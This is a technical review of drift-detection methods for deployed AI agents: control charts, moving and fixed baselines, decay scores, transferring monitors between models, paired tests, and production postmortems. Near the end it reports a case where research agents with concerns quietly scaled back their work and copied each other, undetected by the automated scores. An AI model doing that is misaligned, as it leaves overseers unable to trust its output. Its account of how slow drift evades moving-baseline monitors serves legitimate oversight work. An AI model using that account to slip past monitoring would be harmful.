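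The team then increased how often one agent answered with a stock phrase instead of what it knew, up to 75% of the time. When this increase took 10 steps, the moving-baseline chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the charted number stayed mostly within the limits, even though the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and remained lower.

To find out how often this happens, the team ran 100 replications each of no change, a change over 100 steps and a change over 800. Language-model calls would have cost too much, so they used a simple program that looked up the stored answers instead. It repeated the stock phrase about as often as the real agents, and its results looked similar to theirs. With limits set five standard deviations from the average, the 100-step change produced a clear spike in alarms, but the 800-step change was almost indistinguishable from no change.

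The reason is that a moving baseline follows whatever it measures. An average of the last *w* observations lags (*w* + 1)/2 observations behind the present, so if the quantity rises by β per observation, the gap between the latest value and the baseline settles at

$$\text{gap}=\beta\,\frac{w+1}{2}.$$

A 200-step window lags by about 100 steps. If the team's number had moved at a steady rate throughout the change, the largest gap would have been about an eighth of the total movement for the 800-step change and three-quarters for the 100-step change.

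If the agent in the running example drifts so that its average daily triggers rise by 0.05 each day, the average goes from 20 to 25 after 100 days. A baseline averaged over the previous 28 days is then 24.3, about 0.7 behind. After a year the average is 38 and the gap is still 0.7. A CUSUM chart tuned to a rise from 20 to 25 has an allowance 2.41 above the baseline, and one tuned to a rise from 20 to 22 has an allowance about 1 above it. Both allowances are larger than the gap, so the sum in each chart tends to fall back to zero while the agent's trigger rate nearly doubles.

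A moving baseline also limits the time available to detect a sudden jump. If the average goes from 20 to 25 overnight, the 28-day baseline climbs by 0.18 a day, and after about two weeks the gap is smaller than the allowance of 2.41. By then the expected sum has reached only about 20, barely above the threshold of 18 that gives one false alarm a year. If a few quiet days keep the sum below the threshold during those two weeks, the chart will probably never detect the jump. Helm and colleagues prove that, after a permanent shift in a stable process, the probability of an alarm returns to what it would have been without the shift once the whole window lies after it. They explain that a CUSUM chart with a moving baseline has the same weakness, though it retains any evidence accumulated while the shift was entering the window. They also prove, under further assumptions, that a chart with a moving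 baseline can miss deliberate misbehaviour that develops slowly enough.

It is less clear how far the experiment's other result, the false alarms from a fixed baseline, applies to triggers. The team's number changes with any change in the agents' answers, including a correct update about the weather. Learning increases a trigger count only if the agent then commits more breaches or the monitor raises more false flags. A fixed baseline could therefore work considerably better for triggers than it did here. The team also calculated the number from the complete record, so its value at each step depended partly on later steps, which would not be available to a live chart.

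An operator who needs the baseline to adapt can leave a gap between the baseline period and the present. If the 28-day window ended 90 days ago, its centre is about 104 days ago, and the same drift of 0.05 a day produces a difference of 5.2 triggers instead of 0.7. The baseline still adjusts to legitimate changes, but only after three or four months. Alternatively, the operator can keep the baseline fixed and replace it only after someone has investigated an alarm and found a legitimate cause. Xie likewise suggests that after a detected change, an operator may need to suspend the old calibration and rebuild it.

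Repeated testing can cause false alarms even with a good baseline. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common procedure that compares a rolling window of recent results with a baseline at the 5% significance level and repeats the test after every observation. On two datasets from language-model judges, the procedure gave false alarms in 75% and 67% of streams in which nothing had changed, because it did not correct for repeated testing.

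### Counting by action or by the clock

Some monitors keep a running score that rises with each sign of trouble and then fades. The designer chooses whether it fades with each action or each second. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows that this choice can determine whether the monitor alarms constantly or never.

The study used 20 recorded runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. Each run had 25 to 59 actions. The monitor kept a score modelled on human frustration, which rose after events such as errors and decayed towards 0.1 with a half-life of 150 seconds. It raised an alarm at every action where the score was at least 0.7. The recordings did not include times, so Modgil replayed them with nine different intervals between actions.

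| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached the threshold (of 20) | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

The agent did exactly the same things in every row. At a fast pace the score had no time to fade between errors, so it climbed to the threshold and stayed there. At a slow pace it faded almost completely before the next error. If each action adds *r* to the score on average and Δ*t* seconds pass between actions, the score settles near

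$$0.1+\frac{r}{1-2^{-\Delta t/150}}.$$

In these runs, *r* was between 0.015 and 0.036. For *r* = 0.025, the formula gives 0.47 at 15 seconds per action and 0.20 at 60 seconds. At one second it gives more than 5, so the score stays at its maximum of 1. The formula predicts that the switch from constant alarm to silence happens at 6 to 13 seconds, depending on the run. The observed switches all fell between 1 and 30 seconds, but the prediction was in the right interval for only eight of the 20 runs. Errors come in bursts, which an average rate cannot represent.

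Modgil ruled out the frustration score as the cause by building a much simpler score that added 0.15 for each error and decayed with the same half-life. This score also alarmed constantly in all 20 runs when no time passed between actions, and it never reached the threshold when actions were a minute or more apart. A CUSUM chart that subtracted its allowance once per action gave the same 26 alarms at all nine intervals.

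That invariance follows from the CUSUM calculation, which does not use time, so it is not evidence that the 26 alarms were correct. The chart's allowance was 0.10 errors per action, but the agent made errors in 9% to 64% of its actions. In most runs, the sum would therefore have tended to grow even if the agent was performing normally. A chart like this needs a baseline for ordinary errors before its alarms can indicate a change.

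Much of the constant alarm came from counting every action above the threshold as a new alarm. Modgil also tested a rule that alarmed only when the frustration score first crossed 0.7, and could alarm again only after the score had fallen below 0.5. This rule gave at most three alarms per run at any pace. In a live run of 32 actions, it alarmed once, while the original rule alarmed on 25. The alarms were fewer but not necessarily better timed. Modgil's earlier work had found that three trained annotators agreed only slightly better than chance on when a person should step in, so there was hardly a correct moment for an alarm.

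The study began with a bug in the software used for Modgil's previous paper. The software passed the monitor a time of zero between actions, so the score never faded, and the paper gave the wrong explanation for the constant alarms. The second version of the new paper corrects three more errors, the most important of which concerns how fast real agents work. Modgil measured a median of 1.5 seconds between actions, well within the range of constant alarm, but the measurement covered only 65 intervals from a small model working on small projects, and the first version presented it as true of coding agents in general. According to the correction, a companion study found that a commercial agent with stronger models worked more slowly, and that its shorter sessions never filled the score. The correction does not affect the claim that pace can change the monitor's behaviour, which is based on the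 replays.

Errors during a coding run are similar in form to triggers, since each action either produces one or does not. The main difference is that triggers are tracked over a longer period. Over months, it matters just as much whether a score decays with time or with the number of sessions. Suppose a score gains one point per trigger and halves every seven days. At 2,000 sessions and 20 triggers a day, it settles at about 202. If usage grows to 2,500 sessions a day, the score rises to 252, although the trigger rate is still 1%. If sessions fall to 1,000 a day while the trigger rate doubles, the score stays at 202 and the operator misses the drift. A score that halves every 14,000 sessions avoids both problems, because the level it settles at depends only on the trigger rate.

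Charts that count by session still need risk adjustment. Calendar time also matters to the people affected. A chart that needs 15,000 sessions to detect a drift takes about a week at 2,000 sessions a day but a month at 500 a day.

### Thresholds moved to another model

An operator who replaces the model behind an agent may want to keep the old chart instead of waiting a month for a new baseline. In the running example, a chart tuned to detect a rise from 20 to 25 triggers a day gives one false alarm a year. If the new model normally raises 22 triggers a day on the same work, because the monitor flags its style slightly more often, the same chart will give a false alarm a little less than once a month.

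*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) found a much larger effect. Dubey collected 2,823 agent runs and deliberately introduced faults into many of them, such as corrupted documents, failing tools and sudden changes of goal. A monitor trained on healthy runs used the agent's text, its confidence in each word and its tool use to predict what its next step would look like. A CUSUM chart then added up the prediction errors. Dubey set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of healthy runs would trigger it.

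When Dubey fitted this monitor to runs of Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on matched tasks, it gave false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. It also lost its ability to tell failed runs from healthy ones. The probability that it scored a failed run higher than a healthy one was 0.527, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Refitting the monitor on healthy Llama runs raised this probability to 0.885, so the failures were detectable.

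Changing the threshold could not have fixed the transferred monitor, because this measure does not depend on the threshold. The monitor's entire baseline for healthy behaviour was wrong for the new model. A count of triggers contains far less detail about an agent's style, so changing the model should affect it less, but nobody has tested this. Even the same model can look different under new settings. When Dubey raised the randomness of the agent's output, 36% of healthy runs caused false alarms, even though the healthy runs used for comparison had the same setting.

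Fixed rules transferred better than the statistical monitor. Dubey wrote checks that recalculated a run's stated total from its tool results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. On one set of runs, these checks caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 correct runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. The same checks, unchanged, caught all 110 failures on Llama with no false alarms. But only ten Llama runs were correct, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in four. The checks also need a known way to verify the result, which many policy rules lack.

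In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) reports a second test of transfer, using accuracy in long conversations. Each conversation had 100 turns in which a user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer. Question difficulty increased at set points in 18 conversations per model and stayed the same in 12. Şenol developed the CUSUM settings on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The chart detected the change within 33 turns in six of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and in one of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

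Apart from the transfer problem, the chart could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34, because it averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages. Şenol later tried a CUSUM chart with a fixed baseline from the first 30 turns, again with thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini. It detected 13 of 18 changes on that model, 14 on Llama and 15 on Gemma. False alarms on the level conversations ranged from none of 12 with GPT-4o-mini to three of 12 with Llama, a difference that could be due to chance. Şenol designed the second chart after seeing the first one's results, so its success needs confirmation, but it suggests that much of the original failure came from the chart's design.

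A single conversation is also too short to detect drift reliably. Şenol calculates that if accuracy starts at 80%, a 20-turn average can reliably detect only drops of at least 24 percentage points, even with a single test at the 5% level. Combining six conversations lowers this minimum to 10 points and combining 18 lowers it to 5, since the smallest detectable drop shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. In simulations of the actual charts, which test repeatedly, one conversation was enough only for drops of about 50 points, while the real drops were between 10 and 30. A daily trigger count already combines thousands of sessions, so sample size limits it much less.

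The questions became harder while the model stayed the same, so these were changes in workload. The signal also differed from a trigger because it required knowing the right answers, which an operator rarely knows for users' questions. The closest equivalent in a deployment would be the agent's results on a fixed set of test tasks.

Signals that can be measured without knowing the right answer did not help detect the decline. When Şenol gave the models the full conversation instead of a correct summary of the current state, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within roughly 20 turns, even though the questions did not get harder. Over the conversation, the similarity of GPT-4o-mini's repeated replies to the same question rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.98. The model was answering consistently from a mistaken record of events, so a chart that treated erratic replies as a warning would have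 suggested that it was improving. The decline also began at the first turn, which left no healthy period to use as a baseline.

### Slow changes inside a run

Dubey's monitor caught between 66% and 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of the five sets of runs that included them. Every monitor in the study that relied on surprise at the next step missed slow goal changes. The CUSUM stage was meant to add up small, persistent surprises, but slow drift produced too few of them. The monitor predicts each step from the steps just before it, and a slowly drifting agent's next step closely resembles its last, so the predictor acts much like a moving baseline. Comparing the agent's steps across the whole run did detect slow goal drift, but only weakly.

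When a fault did produce lasting surprises, the advantage of accumulating them grew with time, as expected from the mathematics of CUSUM. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that had no memory. The monitor with memory detected 9 percentage points more failures when a run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points more when at least nine steps remained. A run may end before such a monitor has enough evidence, but a stream of triggers continues for as long as the agent is in use.

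### Warning before the first breach

A trigger chart can detect drift only after the agent starts to raise more triggers. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) examines whether a change in permitted behaviour could give an earlier warning. The study, from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, simulated agents that made 400 decisions at each step. Each decision fell into one of eight categories, one of which was prohibited. At the start, about 1% of decisions were prohibited, the same as the trigger rate in the running example.

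One monitor watched only the share of prohibited decisions, which makes it the closest thing in these experiments to a trigger-rate chart. The other compared the whole distribution of decisions with a fixed reference:

$$M=1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}{\ln 2}.$$

Here *D*<sub>JS</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and ln 2 when they have no category in common. *M* therefore falls from 1 towards 0 as behaviour moves away from the reference. Both monitors were set to give false alarms in at most 5% of unchanged episodes. The distribution monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before prohibited decisions reached 10% of the total, compared with 12 steps for the prohibited-decision monitor.

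The simulation favoured the distribution monitor. The simulated agents spent 70 steps shifting between permitted categories before prohibited decisions increased, which was long enough to account for the extra 53 steps of warning. If an agent began to breach policy without first changing its permitted behaviour, the advantage would disappear, and watching eight categories instead of one could slow detection. The authors say the result applies only to the kind of drift they constructed.

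In a real deployment, the distribution of an agent's actions would also change whenever its users brought different work. This makes the distribution monitor more sensitive to workload changes than a count of triggers, many of which come from a few kinds of risky action. The distribution monitor may still be worth running as a second chart, because it could respond to some changes that no monitoring rule covers, provided they alter how often the agent uses each category of action.

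Later work has treated numbers from another simulation as observations. *Agent Drift* reports that drift cuts task success by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%, and has a median onset of 73 interactions. Both figures come from a simulation that even generated the labels for which answers were correct. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) nevertheless cites them under the heading "Anchoring to observed data" to support a claim that agents without adaptive controls cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations. The simulated figures are not a sound basis for deciding how often to check a real agent.

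### Achieved delay and the theoretical floor

The delay law gives the shortest possible detection delay for a given rate of false alarms, but real detectors can take much longer. Itkin measured the difference for hallucinations, where a language model starts to make statements that its source material does not support. The test used 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination. The detector received 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word), including the model's confidence and whether the text contradicted its source.

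With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the law sets a minimum detection delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the start of a hallucination, but they caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

Most of the shortfall came from reducing the 33 measurements to the single score that the detector added up. The measurements together contained an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, but the score captured only 0.78, which alone raises the predicted delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arose because successive scores were strongly correlated and the texts were too short for the long-run formula to be accurate. Recalibrating the score could not help, because multiplying every score by a constant leaves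 the evidence per token unchanged. Adding a measurement of whether repeated answers agreed did not help either.

Replacing a simple linear score with a more flexible one cut the detection delay by about 13 tokens, while adding a CUSUM to accumulate the scores cut it by between four and five. In the running example, too, a better monitor can shorten the delay more than a better control chart can.

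The delays for the running example were calculated from trigger counts, so they already allow for the information that a monitor loses when it reduces a whole session to a yes or no. This result is therefore not a reason to multiply them by nine. The high share of misses is also partly due to short texts, which end before the detector has enough evidence. Correlation between triggers and errors in the baseline could still lengthen the delays.

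### Recalibrating without erasing the drift

Dubey's results strongly support recalibrating a chart whenever the agent's model changes. But setting a new baseline for each version of the agent can hide slow drift, as can setting one for each version of the monitor. If five versions in a year each set off one more trigger a day than the last on the same work, the average rises from 20 to 25, but a chart that compares each version only with its own baseline won't show the increase.

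The operator can still detect this rise by comparing each new baseline with the original one, as well as using it to set the chart's threshold. If both baselines cover 30 days of independent Poisson counts, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.2 triggers. A rise of one trigger between neighbouring versions is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, but a rise of five since the first version is about four standard errors. The comparison must also allow for changes in the workload.

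The arguments for a fixed point of comparison and for counting sessions instead of days rest mainly on arithmetic and should hold for any agent. The evidence on moving thresholds between models is weaker, because it comes from two studies of small or older models that did not use policy triggers. An operator can test this with little effort by running the new version on stored tasks before release and counting how many triggers the existing monitor raises. If the count differs from the old version's, human reviewers can check whether the new agent breaches policy more often or the monitor misclassifies its behaviour. The new baseline should include only the part of the difference caused by misclassification.

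## Records from deployed agents

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of CUSUM charts, EWMA charts or similar methods on policy triggers from a deployed agent. Xie proposes such monitoring on theoretical grounds. tianpan.co's *Continuous Production Eval* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends a CUSUM chart for the quality scores a judge model gives to live traffic, because those scores tend to drift slowly. It also recommends EWMA for measures that vary by weekday, but this advice is weaker because a running average smooths a weekly pattern without adjusting for it.

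Small deployments produce too few triggers to chart. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) counted guardrail runs and blocked commands in one developer's 74 Claude Code sessions over 25 days, about three sessions a day. At that volume, with the running example's 1% trigger rate, the delay law predicts that detecting a one-quarter increase in the rate would take nearly 19 years. Only four of the 118 agent failures in the developer's ledger were rule violations.

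Large deployments have enough sessions, but their monitors keep changing. Pal and colleagues report that Uber updates its monitor's rules through configuration changes, separately from its software, so the rules can change often. The guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) changes even more, because each round of updates retrains it from scratch on all the examples kept so far.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitoring system the company rebuilt for a model in internal use. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI tuned it during use to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Flag counts from before and after the tuning would not be comparable unless OpenAI rescored the old sessions with the tuned monitor.

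### Watching the model behind the agent

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the nearest thing to a live test, checked 189 commercial API endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that the provider has changed the model or how it runs. The method found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 15% of those monitored. It costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 or more for two alternatives.

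Nobody could check most of these detections. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not share details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. Without the true dates of the changes, the study could not measure how long detection took or what share of changes it missed. It also used a moving baseline of 100 samples, or about four days of hourly checks, which suited sudden changes better than slow ones.

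Many endpoints do not reveal probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that works without them. The method finds prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because even a tiny change to the model can alter how often it gives each one. The paper applies this method to 131 endpoints.

The two methods can give an operator dates to compare with an alarm on the trigger chart, and they can reveal that a provider has replaced the model behind the monitor. Neither can show whether an agent has started to breach policy more often.

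### The same tasks every day

If an agent attempts the same set of tasks every day and the same tests score its work, any change in its scores must come from the agent or from chance, because neither the workload nor the scoring has changed.

MarginLab, a company with no ties to the model developers, has done this with Claude Code since January 2026. Each day it runs 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software problems, through the same command-line program that customers use (*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*). In late January the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over 655 runs, down from a baseline of 58%.

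The standard error of a pass rate over 655 runs is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.9 percentage points. The fall was about two standard errors, so chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time.

A single day provides much less evidence. With 50 runs, the standard error is seven points, so an unchanged agent would score 50% or lower on about one day in six. MarginLab's single-day threshold is about 14 points. If the true pass rate dropped by eight points and stayed there, the daily result would cross that threshold on only about one day in four.

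The 4% figure overstates the strength of the January result for two reasons. First, it treats the 58% baseline as exact. If the baseline had also come from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and the fall only 1.5 standard errors. Second, MarginLab checks the results every day. By a rough calculation, testing a rolling 30-day average daily at the 5% level gives a more than 90% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing each day's result separately adds about 18 more false alarms a year. The tracker needs limits that account for repeated testing, as CUSUM charts and betting methods do.

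But the formula also overstates the noise, because the tasks are the same each time. Suppose the agent always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 15, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 15. Its average is 55%, but only the results on those last 15 tasks vary from day to day. The standard error for one day is then 3.9 points instead of seven. If the baseline were known exactly, a four-point fall over 655 runs would be nearly four standard errors. MarginLab's task-by-task results would show how much the formula overstates the noise in practice.

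A CUSUM chart would suit this tracker. Tuned to a fall from 58% to 54%, with one false alarm a year, it would detect the fall in about 19 days with the noise given by the standard formula, or about eight days with the smaller noise in the example above.

The Claude Code team responded to the January result by reporting that it had introduced a fault in the software around the model on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. Three days of testing amount to about 150 runs, so the fault would have had to lower the pass rate by about 17 points on those days to account for the whole fall. Either the fault was that severe, or chance or some other change contributed. Nobody has published an analysis that separates these explanations.

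The choice of tasks also limits what the tracker can detect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions. If the agent always fails such a task, it does not bias a comparison over time, but running it adds no evidence. Other tasks have tests so loose that incomplete work passes, which could hide a real decline.

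One bad day can look like drift, as a second tracker shows. Brown reports in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* that Claude Code's pass rate rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Opus 4.7 and held for a month. It then slipped, reaching about 52% on the latest day, which Brown describes as real drift. If each day had 50 runs, a 13-point fall would be just under two standard errors, and 95 days of an unchanged agent would include two or three results that low. A week of low results would be better evidence of drift, but Brown gives no weekly figure. Brown also sells a service for switching between models, and so benefits if customers worry about drift.

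### Comparing two versions task by task

A paired test compares two versions of a model on fixed tasks more efficiently than two separate averages do. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed one from Quinn McNemar's 1947 test to find out whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate.

Both versions attempt the same tasks, and the test uses only the tasks that exactly one of them solved. Let *b* be the number that only the old version solved and *c* the number that only the new version solved. If the versions are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been solved by either one, so *b* is distributed like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. If *b* is much larger than this distribution would plausibly produce, the new version is probably worse.

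The gain comes from removing the variation between easy and hard tasks, which affects both versions alike. In a typical comparison where accuracy is about 50%, the versions disagree on about 10% of tasks. Treating the two averages as independent then overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. In one of the team's experiments, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, and the paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002.

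If the versions disagree on a share *p* of tasks, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of δ at the 5% level is approximately

$$N\approx p\left(\frac{2.49}{\delta}\right)^{2}.$$

When two versions of an agent run the same tasks and disagree on 10% of them, detecting a four-point fall takes about 390 tasks. Comparing the versions' separate averages would take about 1,900 tasks for each version.

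Some disagreements occur even when nothing important has changed. For example, rounding errors in the hardware can alter a model's answer when the developer has only changed how requests are grouped. Harmless disagreements should go both ways equally often, so the paired test allows for them, unlike a simple count of disagreements.

Paired tests are less helpful for rare breaches. Suppose an operator runs an old and a new agent on 2,000 stored tasks. The old agent sets off a trigger on 20 tasks and the new one on 25, including ten tasks where both do. That leaves 10 tasks where only the old agent does and 15 where only the new one does. If the two agents had the same trigger rate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction 21% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference this large would take about 12,000 tasks.

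Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks on which versions of an agent are unlikely to disagree, since these add to the cost of testing but provide almost no evidence. For policy breaches, that means choosing tasks that tempt the agent to break a rule. Results from these tasks would show whether the agent has changed, but not how often it breaches policy in ordinary use.

### How Anthropic found its own faults

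Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of changes that made its products worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers three faults in the systems that run its models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026. The table gives the time from each change to the first fix or reversal, including the time spent on diagnosis.

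| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output on one type of chip | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty selection of the next token | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 10 to 18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
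| Loss of earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, and two days later it was 16%. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change.

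A daily tracker could not have found the fault in its early weeks. If 0.8% of test runs had been affected and all of them had failed, a pass rate of 58% would have fallen by less than half a point. It would take about 45,000 runs for a drop that small to reach two standard errors, or two and a half years at 50 runs a day. If 16% of runs had been affected and all of them had failed, the pass rate would have fallen by nine points, and two or three days of runs would have been enough to detect it.

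Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed the problem. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, where routing faults can affect the results.

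In spring 2026, users again noticed problems before evaluations detected them. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By 14 April the complaints had reached the press (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). The fault that deleted earlier reasoning affected only sessions idle for more than an hour. It passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company.

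Weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the instruction to write less. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. By the formula above, with disagreement on 10% of tasks, reliably detecting a three-point drop takes about 690 tasks.

Each of the six changes was sudden, but together they looked gradual or erratic because each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. In the running example, suppose 10% of sessions are resumed after a break and a fault doubles their trigger rate. The total rises from 20 triggers a day to 22, which would take 61 days to detect under the delay law. A separate chart for resumed sessions would show a rise from two a day to four, which would take about eight days to detect, but the operator would have to choose that grouping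 in advance.

User complaints may also be a poor substitute for a trigger chart. Users notice when an agent becomes forgetful or writes bad code, but if it begins to skip an approval step, the work may get done faster and they have no reason to complain.

Changes in what users can see cause errors in the other direction. In April 2026 a user published an analysis of their Claude Code session logs. bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, replied that the findings were partly due to an update that hid the model's reasoning from the interface without reducing it. Anyone measuring reasoning by what the interface displayed would have seen a drop.

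### When the record is empty

When a monitor stops running, the lack of alerts can look like good behaviour. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, one of Anthropic's safety classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone had used an internal testing setting that turned off the classifier's logging as well as blocking. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations with another model, reviewed 62 that the model had flagged as high-risk, and found no misuse that had given attackers practical help.

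If a stream normally averages 20 triggers a day, the probability of a day with none is about two in a billion, so even the simplest chart for detecting falls in the count would catch a stopped monitor immediately. The chart needs a baseline, so it can't detect that a monitor has never run on a source of traffic. Planting breaches in that traffic would reveal that it isn't being monitored.

The same commentary describes a change in behaviour that no automated check detected. Several agents were working on a research task for Anthropic and sharing a notebook. One agent had concerns about the task, so it decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and it wrote this in the notebook. Other agents did the same. The automated scores stayed normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slow and read the notebook. The notebook made the cause easy to find,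 but agents could change their behaviour in this way without recording it.

These accounts are valuable because they involve real users and traffic, with the overlapping causes that experiments leave out. They cannot give a reliable average detection delay because they omit changes that nobody has noticed. They also cannot show how often evaluations fail, because faults that evaluations stop before release do not lead to postmortems.

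Even the dates of faults are reconstructed afterwards. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic announced that one of its faults had lasted from 26 August to 5 September (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). Three days later, Anthropic added in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the fault had also affected another model, Opus 3. Someone scoring a chart against the original dates would have counted a correct alarm from Opus 3 users on 10 September as false.

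An operator could estimate how many behavioural changes remain undetected from the overlap between two ways of finding drift, just as ecologists estimate how many animals they have not seen from the overlap between two separate catches. If evaluations find six changes, user reports find eight, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 8/4 = 12. The operator knows of ten, so about two remain undetected. This estimate is probably too low, because both methods find large changes more easily than small ones. Operators cannot get the overlap from published postmortems, which leave out most of what evaluations catch. They would need a private log of every change found, recording which method found it first and whether the other found it independently.
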